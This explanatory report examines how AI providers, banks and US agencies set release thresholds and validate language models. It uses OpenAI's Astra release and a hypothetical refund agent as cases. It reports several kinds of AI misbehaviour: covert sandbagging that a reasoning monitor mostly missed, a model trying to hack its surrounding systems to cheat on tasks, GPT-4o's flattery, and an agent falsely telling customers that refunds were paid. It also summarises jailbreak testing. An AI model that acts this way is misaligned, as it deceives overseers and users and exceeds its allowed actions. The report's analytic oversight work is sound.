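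On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, 27 days after its first warning. Whether this followed the framework depends on how one reads the instruction to halt. On a lenient reading, OpenAI had nothing left to halt, because it had specified its safeguards by the time it made the formal finding. But if a provider can delay the finding until its safeguards are ready, the threshold will never halt anything. OpenAI did at least start work before the formal finding, as the framework requires when a model seems likely to cross a threshold.

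It's also hard to check whether the safeguards met a Critical standard. *Path to Astra* states that they must "robustly prevent" malicious use and rapidly detect and contain unauthorised actions by the model, but gives no measurable level for either. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on August 18. The system card published with Astra used the 2025 definition.

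The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends whether to release a model. OpenAI's leadership decides, and a committee of its board oversees the decision. The framework lets the group seek outside opinions but doesn't require approval from anyone outside the company.

### The conditions of Astra's release

OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers and planned to give vetted defenders access later. It trained the model to resist *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get around its refusals. In one set of cyber tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky get a version of the model that refuses more. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. However, OpenAI's own searches found some that produced help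 with attacks, and it added protections against them.

The other danger was that Astra might attack something without being asked. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Six days after the release, OpenAI added to the system card that finding no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

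OpenAI also put an automated monitor on Astra's reasoning and actions, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, OpenAI told both models to answer questions about dangerous subjects badly on purpose and to hide that they were doing so. A monitor that read their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model covertly underperformed. Because OpenAI had instructed Astra to hide its ability, the test isn't evidence that the model does so unprompted. But a model that did could stay below any threshold based on its test scores.

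API customers learned much more about GPT-6 Astra than they had about GPT-4o. OpenAI warned before the release that its checks might slow or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user can sometimes review it and continue. If the monitor stops a task run through the API, the customer can't resume it. Business customers can arrange for an alert.

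The protection also depends on how a firm connects to the model. OpenAI doesn't apply this monitor to its Chat Completions API, because the model can't reason and use tools at the same time there. The monitor covers every request made through the newer Responses API, but it can't automatically pause some of them. A retailer using Astra should find out which case applies to its agent and make sure that a task stopped halfway doesn't leave a refund unrecorded or result in a second payment when someone tries again. A refund agent doesn't need to be able to break into operating systems, so the retailer could avoid some of these problems by choosing GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI rated High.

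### Fixed limits and judgement

OpenAI's framework combines fixed limits with judgement. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance to suggest that a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group then considers all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

Astra's results show why a provider might want that freedom. The model passed the indicative threshold on three of four tests for High biological capability, but OpenAI thought two of those tests might have become too easy to be informative. A rule that a perfect score on ExploitBench meant a Critical rating would have relied on a test whose answers the model might have memorized. OpenAI still gave Astra the higher rating in both areas, but a provider under more commercial pressure could use the same doubts to justify a lower one.

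The GPT-4o update shows a weakness in both fixed limits and judgement. A fixed limit on sycophancy would have helped only if OpenAI had tested for it, and the only warning came from people's impressions. But the managers who ignored that warning were also using judgement. One solution is to let a company block a release on judgement alone, but never let it use judgement to excuse a result that exceeds a fixed limit. OpenAI's promise to block launches based on testers' impressions covers the first part of this rule.

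### The model or the system

A threshold can apply to the model with its safeguards removed or to the system that customers will use, and this choice can determine whether the model crosses it. Astra scored 63% on 60 questions about practical laboratory knowledge, well below OpenAI's indicative threshold of 80%, but it refused many of them. As a deliberately cautious estimate, OpenAI counted the refusals as correct, which raised the score to 90%.

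Under its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI would run the same tests before and after adding safeguards, and could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was "medium" or below. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI instead rates the model's capability and separately judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. This makes it harder to mistake a model that refuses for one that lacks the ability. But it also replaces a required risk rating with a judgement that the safeguards are good enough.

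Testing the model without safeguards shows what could happen if someone stole it or defeated the safeguards. If that result alone decided the release, Astra would have been withheld even for harmless uses such as answering questions about sofas. Applying the threshold to the whole system, including its safeguards, allows useful products to be released, but the result depends on how hard the testers tried to break the safeguards. For the refund agent, the retailer should apply its threshold to the whole system, because an unjustified payment costs the same whether the model or a filter failed.

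### Absolute limits and comparisons with rivals

A provider can also judge a model by how much risk it adds to what competitors have already released. If a rival sells an equally dangerous model with weak protections, withholding a second one may do little good. OpenAI's framework therefore allows it to reduce its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. When OpenAI announced this rule, it said it would first confirm that the risk had changed and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also find that lowering its requirements doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

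The last condition limits a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. If every developer adopted this rule, their safeguards could fall to just above those of the least careful company. If that company then weakened its safeguards further, the others could follow. An absolute limit wouldn't change with the competition, but a company that kept to it might lose customers to a less careful rival without making anyone safer. When OpenAI announced Astra's release, it relied on the strength of its own safeguards and didn't invoke this rule.

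### What a stricter threshold costs

No test separates safe releases from harmful ones perfectly. A *false alarm* delays a release that would have been fine, and a *miss* lets a harmful one through. In this invented example, a provider plans 100 updates, ten of which would make a chatbot seriously sycophantic. It tests each for flattery and blocks those that score above a threshold. The good updates average 30 points and the bad ones 50, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points. Each false alarm delays a release by two weeks.

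| Block if the score is above | False alarms (of 90 good updates) | Misses (of 10 bad updates) | Weeks lost to false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 45 | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 40 | 14 | 2 | 28 |
| 35 | 28 | 1 | 56 |

Lowering the threshold from 50 to 45 stops two more bad updates and causes four more false alarms. Lowering it from 40 to 35 stops only one more bad update and causes 14 more false alarms, which add 28 weeks of delay. As the threshold falls, each additional bad update stopped comes with more false alarms because the provider has to block more updates with scores typical of good ones.

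Whether the last step is worthwhile depends on the harm. OpenAI could withdraw the flattering GPT-4o in about a day, although it couldn't undo what users had already done on the model's advice. It also couldn't undo an attack that someone had carried out with Astra's help. A provider should therefore accept many more false alarms for severe, irreversible harm than for an annoying personality. A firm that tests a model before deploying it can make the same calculation for its own product and set a stricter limit than the provider's.

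A better test can reduce both kinds of error. The provider might halve the variation in scores by using more prompts or grading the replies more consistently. A threshold of 40 would then produce about two false alarms and almost no misses. GPT-4o had no sycophancy test, so adding one would have been the largest improvement.

### What providers have committed themselves to

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks, including OpenAI's, against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%.

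The companies were particularly weak on thresholds, and all scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. For important steps such as pausing development, most used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and often left unclear who made the final decision. Several measured risk relative to competitors. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

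The scores depend partly on the standard of comparison. Nuclear and aviation companies have had decades to develop their rules, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in a younger industry. They assessed what companies had written down, so a company might do better or worse in practice. The study also predates the changes of 2026. Still, a customer can't tell from the words "may consider" whether a provider will stop a release.

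### What companies do with other people's findings

A provider can also learn about a danger from outsiders, before or after a release. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, examined whether companies act on such findings. It collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, and identified 179 findings that met its criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), it found no specific and proportionate public response from the company.

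A response counted only if it was a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the measure publicly and explicitly attribute it to the finding. The 86% would therefore include findings where the company quietly fixed the problem or announced a fix without crediting the evaluator. The share of findings that companies actually ignored could be much lower.

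For a deploying firm, though, a secret fix is only slightly better than none. The retailer wouldn't know whether the version it uses contains the fix or whether to remove its own workaround. Companies can respond publicly when they choose to, as Anthropic did when it revised its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 after METR's criticism. Governments did little about adverse findings. Of the 211 that the Belfer Center could trace, 40 had some documented effect on policy, and only one led to binding action.

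### Do providers move the thresholds?

Providers argue that they need room for judgement because they can't foresee what models will be able to do or which tests will still work. For example, the first part of OpenAI's 2023 definition of Critical in cybersecurity required a model to find and exploit flaws "across all software projects", which no tester could ever establish. The 2025 version requires this only for "many" well-protected critical systems. That change made Critical easier to reach, and a company bound by the original wording might have had a better excuse for rating Astra only High. Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be a practical response to technical uncertainty.

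Critics suspect that providers use this freedom mostly in their own favour. The 2023 framework also tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI dropped this category in April 2025, saying it didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing and thought OpenAI should still track the risk, even though society also needed to respond to it. AI Lab Watch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, considered the new version clearer and better structured. But it objected that the sections on safeguards didn't say how certain OpenAI had to be that they worked, so the framework wasn't "much of a commitment".

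Critics had more reason for concern in August 2026, when OpenAI was rewriting its rules just as a model reached their highest level. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for this work, a claim OpenAI disputes. The company said it was tightening its standards, and the measures it announced were stricter than before. Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI's staff could use it widely, whereas in 2025 the company's deception tests had mostly served to track progress. The available evidence therefore shows that OpenAI wrote the rules, judged whether it had met them and was free to revise them, but not that it weakened them to release Astra.

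A provider could keep room for judgement and still make its changes easier to trust. It could apply a new threshold only to models it hasn't begun to test, and report results under both the old and new rules for one release. OpenAI did something like this with its tests for Critical biological capability. When it replaced two of the three older tests with three new ones, it still published Astra's results on the two it was retiring. Astra was below the indicative threshold on all of them, so readers could see that the change of tests hadn't affected the rating.

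## How banks test models they buy

OpenAI's thresholds governed what OpenAI would release, but a firm that builds a product on someone else's model needs rules for its own launch. Banks have the oldest detailed set of such rules. They have long used statistical models to decide who gets a loan or to estimate how much they could lose in a market crash, and they buy some of these from vendors that keep the workings secret. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which both supervise US banks, issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing such models. They replaced it in April 2026, but the original is more useful to the furniture retailer because it goes into more detail about purchased models.

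### What SR 11-7 asked of buyers

A bank loses the same money from a faulty model whether it built the model or bought it. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SR 11-7 Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) therefore told banks to validate purchased models as well as their own. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) later adopted the guidance too. According to the FDIC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024), a bank should require the vendor to explain the product's design and intended use, supply test results, and say where the product may work badly. The bank should also ask what data the vendor used and check that it resembles the bank's own customers, because a credit model built on data from homeowners, for example, may misjudge students.

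The bank has to validate its own use of the model, even if the vendor provides evidence from its tests. If the bank can't see the code, it can rely more on two methods that don't require it. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing the inputs slightly and checking that the output changes by a sensible amount. For example, if an applicant's income rises by $100, the predicted risk of default should barely change. *Benchmarking* means comparing the model's output with another model or data source. Agreement is only weak reassurance, since both could be wrong.

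After launch, the bank should compare the model's predictions with what happened to its own customers. It should review every model at least once a year and validate any material change. It also needs a plan for losing the vendor and enough in-house knowledge to manage without it.

The people who validate a model generally shouldn't be its developers or users, or have a stake in its approval. As the guidance rightly notes, users rarely challenge a result that benefits them. If the refund agent halves the retailer's customer service costs, for example, the head of customer service shouldn't decide whether it is safe.

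### Approve, restrict or reject

A validation can end in three ways. If it finds no significant fault, the bank can use the model for the purpose it tested. If it finds significant faults, the bank should forbid use or allow it only "under very tight constraints" until someone fixes them. If the faults are too severe to fix within the model's design, the bank should reject the model. If a bank can't do the necessary tests before launch, for instance because it has too little data, it should record that fact, tell the model's users and senior management, and add other controls.

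The guidance doesn't name anyone who can overrule a rejection, and nothing in it lets the business unit that wants the model overrule the people who tested it. It gives the bank's risk-control staff the authority to restrict a model, and their managers should have enough influence to get problems fixed. The staff can also let a model skip the usual validation steps temporarily, subject to safeguards such as a deadline and limits on use. The board is ultimately responsible and can order changes if the risk is too high.

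Temporary exceptions are a weakness because a bank could keep renewing them. The guidance is meant to prevent this by having banks list exceptions in their model inventory and having internal auditors check that validations happen on time.

### Validating the refund agent

Suppose the retailer gives the job to an employee from its fraud team who had no part in building the agent. She chooses three tests of 300 conversations each and writes down the pass marks before running them. The retailer's staff make the first two kinds of mistake in about 2% of cases, and she wants to be 95% confident that the agent makes them less often. She therefore allows at most one failure in each of those two tests, since one failure in 300 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%. She allows no failures in the test of hidden instructions, because an attacker who finds one that works will use it again.

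| What happens in the conversation | Failures allowed | Failures found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer wants a refund that isn't owed | 1 | 1 | Pass |
| The order database or payment software returns something unexpected | 1 | 12 | Fail |
| The customer forwards an email with hidden instructions to pay | 0 | 0 | Pass |

All 12 failures in the second test came from the 100 conversations in which the payment software declined a refund. In each failure, the agent told the customer that their money was on its way. The other 200 conversations were about lost parcels and cancelled orders.

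The agent therefore can't launch as planned, but the retailer can isolate the fault. The validator approves the agent on condition that it leaves the conversation once it submits a refund. The payment software then sends the customer a fixed message saying whether the payment went through, and staff answer any further questions. She repeats the second test on the restricted system with new messages, because the developers have now seen the old ones. If the false statements had occurred in all kinds of conversation, no such restriction would have contained them, and she should have rejected the agent.

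Few customers would be affected, because the payment software rarely declines a refund. That may be a good reason to set a different pass mark for the next validation, but not to change this one. The finance director could still grant a written exception, for example for 30 days with a $20 refund limit and an employee checking every declined payment.

### The American replacement and the British rules

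On April 17, 2026, the three US regulators replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, SR 26-2. They also withdrew several related documents, including the OCC's examiner handbook on model risk management, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, though they can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor model management. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before finishing validation if it sets suitable controls.

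The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2) still says that banks should understand, validate and monitor the models they buy. But its section on purchased models is much shorter than before and omits the earlier instructions to require test results from the vendor and to plan for losing the vendor.

A footnote in the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", so the guidance doesn't apply to a bank's own version of the refund agent. The old guidance may not have applied either, because it covered methods that produce numbers, and a chatbot produces text. Still, the Consumer Bankers Association's *CBA Comment on Docket OSTP TECH 2025 0067* (2025) argued that the old guidance's principles should apply to AI bought from vendors, and complained that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently.

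Regulators still supervise banks' use of chatbots. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that the general expectations for managing risk apply to generative AI. But American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that bankers now have to work out the details themselves. The regulators have said they will ask the public for information on banks' use of generative and agentic AI, though The Daily Record (2026) notes that this request would not create new rules. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) still described the request as planned. It is defensible to leave a fast-changing technology out of guidance that may last 15 years, but for now banks have no common list of evidence to demand from language model providers.

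Britain took the other approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its principles in *SS1/23* (2023), which took effect in May 2024. They cover every model that informs business decisions, including purchased ones, "regardless of technology". According to Financial Institutions News' *BoE and PRA respond on AI in financial services*, the regulators deliberately included factors relevant to AI and intended to build on them in 2026.

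| | US, 2011 | US, 2026 | UK, SS1/23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models; the FDIC generally left out those under $1 billion | Mainly those over $30 billion | Those with permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models |
| Purchased models | Get evidence from the vendor, validate, monitor, plan for losing the vendor | Understand, validate, monitor | Same principles as for models built in-house |
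| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Included if it informs business decisions |
| Responsibility | Board and senior management | Clearly defined roles | An identified senior manager for the whole framework |

For a refund agent, the British version has a practical advantage because it identifies a person responsible for the whole system of controls. A dispute between the validator and the sales team would presumably go to that person.

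### How banks are coping

Most of the public evidence on banks and purchased language models comes from meetings. In October 2025, the consulting firm Oliver Wyman brought together heads of model risk from ten UK banks and building societies, who described gaps in how banks classify, list, monitor and validate AI models (Oliver Wyman, 2025). Listing may be the most basic gap, since a bank can't validate a model it doesn't know it is using.

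Purchased AI seems especially difficult to assess. MLex's *UK FCA flags challenges overseeing AI use by third-party suppliers in finance* (2026) reports findings by the Financial Conduct Authority, another UK regulator, from about 140 firms. The regulator found that firms struggle to judge whether a supplier's use of AI fits their own risk rules. ITFA (2025), an industry group for trade finance, has tried to help with a common framework for banks and vendors, which includes a sample model card and a list of requirements for AI vendors.

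Banks seem to want to keep the British rules. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) reports that banks and insurers supported the PRA's approach and said it left them room to innovate. They were talking to their own supervisor, though, so they had a reason to avoid criticism. None of these accounts gives the results of a validation, and it isn't clear how often a bank has restricted or rejected a language model.

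### Where language models fit badly

The traditional methods suit models that make predictions. If a credit model gives 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default, the bank can later check whether about 30 default. A chatbot's reply has no such outcome to check, and many different replies can be acceptable, so the validator has to decide which failures to count, such as a payment that wasn't owed or a false statement about an order. Tone and helpfulness are harder to measure, but they can matter too, as GPT-4o's flattery showed.

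The retailer can still run a sensitivity analysis by rewording a refund request, adding spelling mistakes or changing the customer's name, and then checking that the agent makes the same decision. It can also benchmark the agent against a second model or its own staff.

A provider can also change a hosted model without the customer noticing, and a bank can't validate a material change it doesn't know about. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) list disruption from model updates among the risks of depending on a few AI providers. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* concludes that checks at launch aren't enough and that firms need to monitor the model in use.

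The retailer could run 100 test messages every week and investigate if two or more fail. If the agent normally fails on 0.3% of such messages, this rule would raise a false alarm in about 4% of weeks. If an update raised the failure rate to 3%, the rule would catch it within a week about 80% of the time and within two weeks about 96% of the time. These figures assume that failures are independent. The rule would probably take much longer to catch a smaller increase. Staying on one fixed version of the model (version pinning) avoids most surprises until the provider retires that version. The retailer should have validated a second model by then.

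If the training data is secret, the retailer can't check whether it resembles the retailer's customers, as SR 11-7 recommended, or whether it included a public test and its answers. Writing new test messages based on the retailer's own customers solves the second problem but only partly solves the first, because the messages cover only the kinds of customer the retailer thought to include. If the retailer forgot customers who write in Finnish, a description of the training data might have reminded it to include them.

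### The same prompt on three models

Choosing a model with good published scores may not reduce this work. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* that such scores can't establish how a finished system will behave. They found that none of 16 well-known benchmarks scored whether a reply helps the user check it. Only τ-bench, the predecessor of the retail test in the Opus 4.6 card, fully measured how a model works under a company's rules.

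They then ran an experiment, published in May 2026, with Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical questions under four different system prompts, which produced 180 transcripts. One prompt was plain, and the other three told the model to ask for missing details, to propose a plan first, or to state its confidence and assumptions and suggest ways to check the answer. Two people who didn't know which prompt the model had received scored each transcript from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user verify the answer. Three of the questions contained all the necessary details and served as a control.

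On the other 12 questions, the checking prompt raised Claude's average from 0.42 to 2.00, the highest possible score. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 with every prompt. Llama responded weakly to the prompts and did best with the plain one. Claude also kept adding checks to the control questions, so the checking prompt might make a refund agent tediously cautious about simple requests.

The paper found that the checking prompt had no effect on GPT-4o, but it also prints a sample conversation, which wasn't part of the scored set, where GPT-4o follows the prompt. It states its confidence, lists its assumptions and explains how to verify the answer, and the paper gives this reply a 2. The prompt evidently can work on GPT-4o, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on the finding. The samples were also small, at 12 replies per model and prompt. The scorers judged the text, so the study doesn't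 show whether users checked the answers or made better decisions.

Claude went from near the bottom of the scale to the top when the prompt changed, which is a problem for a firm that relies on a provider's scores. The retailer can use such scores to choose which models to test, but not to approve its own agent. If it changes models, it also can't assume that a prompt that fixed a problem in the old model will fix it in the new one.

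Vishwarupe and colleagues go too far when they treat a model's score as the most a system built on it can achieve. The Claude.ai system prompt, for example, made Anthropic's model safer.

### Can a small firm afford this?

A large bank has a department for validating models, while a small retailer may have one developer and no statistician. If every firm had to test models the way a large bank does, many would give up on AI or skip the tests.

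The usual reply is that firms should test more when the stakes are higher, and the bank rules already work partly this way. SR 11-7 scaled the rigour of validation to the model's importance and complexity. Under the FDIC version, simpler banks that used vendors' models might not need their own technical model developers, as long as they chose models that suited their business. Firms can also share the work. The PRA's *PS6/23* lets a subsidiary rely on its parent group's validation under certain conditions. Similarly, a software company that sells refund agents to hundreds of shops could run the main tests once, leaving each shop to test its own prompt and refund rules.

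The three tests above take less work than they seem to. The retailer can use the payment log to grade two of them automatically. An employee could read the 300 conversations in the other test in ten hours, at two minutes each. Writing 900 realistic messages would probably take longer, although the retailer can adapt old customer messages.

Limiting the size of each refund can also lower the stakes. Suppose a small shop runs only 60 tests and finds no failures. The true failure rate could still be about 4.9%, so if 1,000 customers a year ask for refunds they aren't owed, the agent might pay 49 of them. With a $20 limit per refund, that would cost at most $980 a year, and a larger test might not be worth the money. With a $500 limit, it could cost $24,500. The shop should also cap the total the agent can pay in a day, because a fraudster who finds a trick that works will use it again.

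A firm's size is a poor guide to how much its models could harm customers. The $30 billion threshold makes sense if the main worry is a bank's own finances, but a wrongly refused loan hurts an applicant just as much at a small bank. Even a two-doctor clinic's chatbot could give a patient dangerous advice about medication. If the clinic can't afford to test the chatbot's medical advice properly, it can use the chatbot only to book appointments and have staff answer medical questions.

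## How the US government buys language models

The US federal government is the world's largest buyer of goods and services, so it can often write its own contracts with suppliers (Crowell & Moring, *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, 2025). In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Memo M-26-04 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to write this requirement into their contracts (Vought, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, 2025). An earlier OMB memo, M-25-21, covers what agencies must do before they use AI for important decisions, and when they must stop. During 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which sets up contracts that other agencies buy through, wrote a standard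 clause for AI.

### What agencies must request

M-26-04 applies to any language model an agency buys, including one inside a larger software product. It exempts national security systems, free open-source models, and AI that a contractor uses only for its own administration. For everything else, the agency must request four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card
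- resources for users, such as tutorials and developer guides
- a way for users to report outputs that break the memo's principles, which can be as simple as an email address

Only the cards are likely to contain test results. The memo notes that they often summarise the training process, the risks found and the model's benchmark scores, but it doesn't specify what they must include, so a two-page system card and a 200-page one would both satisfy the request. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, Hickok (2026) warns that vendors could give generic answers, and uses xAI's Grok as an example. xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. The card it published later acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail about reducing it, and the updated card for Grok 4.1 didn't contain the word "bias".

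Hickok also objects that complaints go to the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. This is only partly true for agency staff, because M-26-04 separately requires each agency to set up a process for its staff to report bad outputs. Members of the public who use a government chatbot may have no such process.

If an agency needs more information, for example because the public will use the model, it can also request:

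| Subject | What the agency may request |
|---|---|
| Training and operation | System prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, attempts to provoke biased answers, training done abroad, changes made to satisfy foreign regulators |
| Evaluations | Results and methods of bias tests, scores for honesty and accuracy on clear and ambiguous questions, sometimes in several languages |
| Customer controls | Tools for adding instructions, comparing models or tracing an answer to its sources |
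| Changes by a reseller | Prompts, filters or further training that the seller added to another company's model |

The furniture retailer would benefit most from the system prompts and filters, since Anthropic's own prompt made its model much safer in tests. Neither list includes the version tested or the number of trials, but an agency could ask for both as part of the method.

Vought tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding sensitive technical data such as a model's weights. Agencies lose little without this data. For example, an agency that wants to know whether a chatbot answers tax questions truthfully will learn more from asking it 500 tax questions than from examining its weights.

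### Truthfulness and neutrality, not safety

M-26-04 covers truthfulness and political neutrality, not safety in general. Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must not slant their answers "in favor of ideological dogmas", and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A model could satisfy both principles and still obey instructions hidden in an email or help someone break into a computer.

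Some of this overlaps with safety. If a customer asks whether a refund has gone through and the agent wrongly says yes, it has given an untruthful answer to a factual question. Agencies can also use the vendor's documents to compare bids on safety, provided the invitation to bid lists safety as a criterion.

The administration's stated aim is for agencies to get reliable outputs without "harmful ideological biases or social agendas". The president's order criticised AI models that had changed the race or sex of historical figures in images. The aim is reasonable, since citizens of any party would have reason to object to a tax office chatbot that favoured another party. But there is no agreed test for neutrality. M-26-04 suggests giving the model pairs of prompts on political topics, but it doesn't specify which topics to use or how much the responses may differ.

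Suppose an agency writes 200 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair favouring party A and the other favouring party B. The model treats both requests alike in 184 pairs. In 12 pairs it refuses only the request that favours party A, and in four it refuses only the one that favours party B. If the model had no leaning, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a leaning at best. A larger test could show whether the difference is real, but not whether it is unfair. Some of the 12 refused requests may have asked the model to defend a false claim, in which case the truthfulness principle would support the refusal. Someone has to decide which requests are equivalent, and people with different politics will often disagree.

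GSA's clause has a similar problem because it lets the government test models for "unsolicited ideological content" but doesn't define the phrase. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could call content ideological as a pretext for rejecting a vendor. The procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman thinks the neutrality requirement is technically and contractually unworkable.

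Hickok, by contrast, objects to vendors evaluating themselves. M-26-04 lets agencies rely on a vendor's own bias scores and, unlike an earlier OMB memo on buying AI, doesn't mention independent evaluation. Hickok's organisation and others warned OMB that Grok had produced Holocaust denial talking points and claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. As of March 2026, the government was still expanding its use of Grok.

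### When a vendor refuses to correct a failure

Agencies are supposed to state in each contract which of these requirements are "material to eligibility and payment". If an agency finds that a model breaks one of them, it can ask the vendor to correct the problem. If the vendor refuses, the agency can terminate the contract for default, meaning the vendor's failure to perform. Crowell & Moring add that a vendor that fails to meet a material requirement may also face exclusion from future contracts and liability under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government.

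A single bad answer therefore doesn't end the contract, which is sensible because every language model gives some bad answers. But M-26-04 doesn't define corrective action or set a deadline for it, so a vendor that reduces its rate of false answers from 4% to 3% can argue that it has taken corrective action. A better contract would require a specific result, such as a failure rate below 1% within 30 days. A test of 500 new questions would show this with 95% confidence only if the model failed no more than one.

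Threatening to terminate the contract also doesn't guarantee that the vendor will fix the problem. A vendor with many other customers may prefer to lose the contract, and the agency then has to find another model.

Agencies need to add these terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", though they should do so before extending a contract. Hickok calls this a massive loophole because most of the leading providers already had federal contracts. xAI, for example, signed an 18-month contract in September 2025. M-26-04 expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

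### When an agency must stop using a system

Broader safety rules apply to how agencies use AI. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also known as memo M-25-21, requires extra precautions for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. A chatbot that tells flood victims when an office opens wouldn't qualify, but one that recommends which victims should receive aid probably would, even if an employee approves every payment.

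Before deploying a high-impact system, the agency must test it in a way that reflects real use. An agency without access to the model can query the service and observe the answers, or send test data to the vendor and receive the results. The first method is safer because the vendor doesn't run the test. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the system's expected benefit with the existing process, examines the quality of the data, and considers effects on privacy and civil rights. After deployment, the agency must monitor the system and provide human oversight, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

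Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following these practices. If a high-impact use doesn't comply, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. An agency also needs a plan for suspending a system that performs badly, and has to stop using it if it can't properly reduce the risk. The compliance rule is easier to enforce than the performance rule because an outsider can check whether an impact assessment exists. M-25-21 sets no failure rate at which performance becomes unacceptable, so each agency has to choose its own.

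Only an agency's Chief AI Officer can waive a requirement, and the officer can't delegate this power. The officer must explain in writing why compliance would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days and publishes a summary, and the officer must certify every year that the waiver is still valid. A small, temporary pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies the pilot and the agency follows the practices where it can.

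Publication makes these waivers easier to scrutinise than a bank's internal exceptions, but an agency can renew them indefinitely. The Chief AI Officer also has a conflict of interest because the job includes promoting the use of AI. M-25-21 partly addresses this, much as SR 11-7 did for banks, by having the officer set up an independent review of high-impact uses before the agency accepts the risk.

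### GSA's contract clause

GSA published a first draft of its clause in March 2026, after the government's "very public breakup with Anthropic" (Burr & Forman, *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, 2026). The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have let the government use a vendor's system for "any lawful Government purpose" and forbidden the system to refuse a task because of the vendor's own policies. That ban could have made the product less safe, since refusals are one of the main safeguards against misuse.

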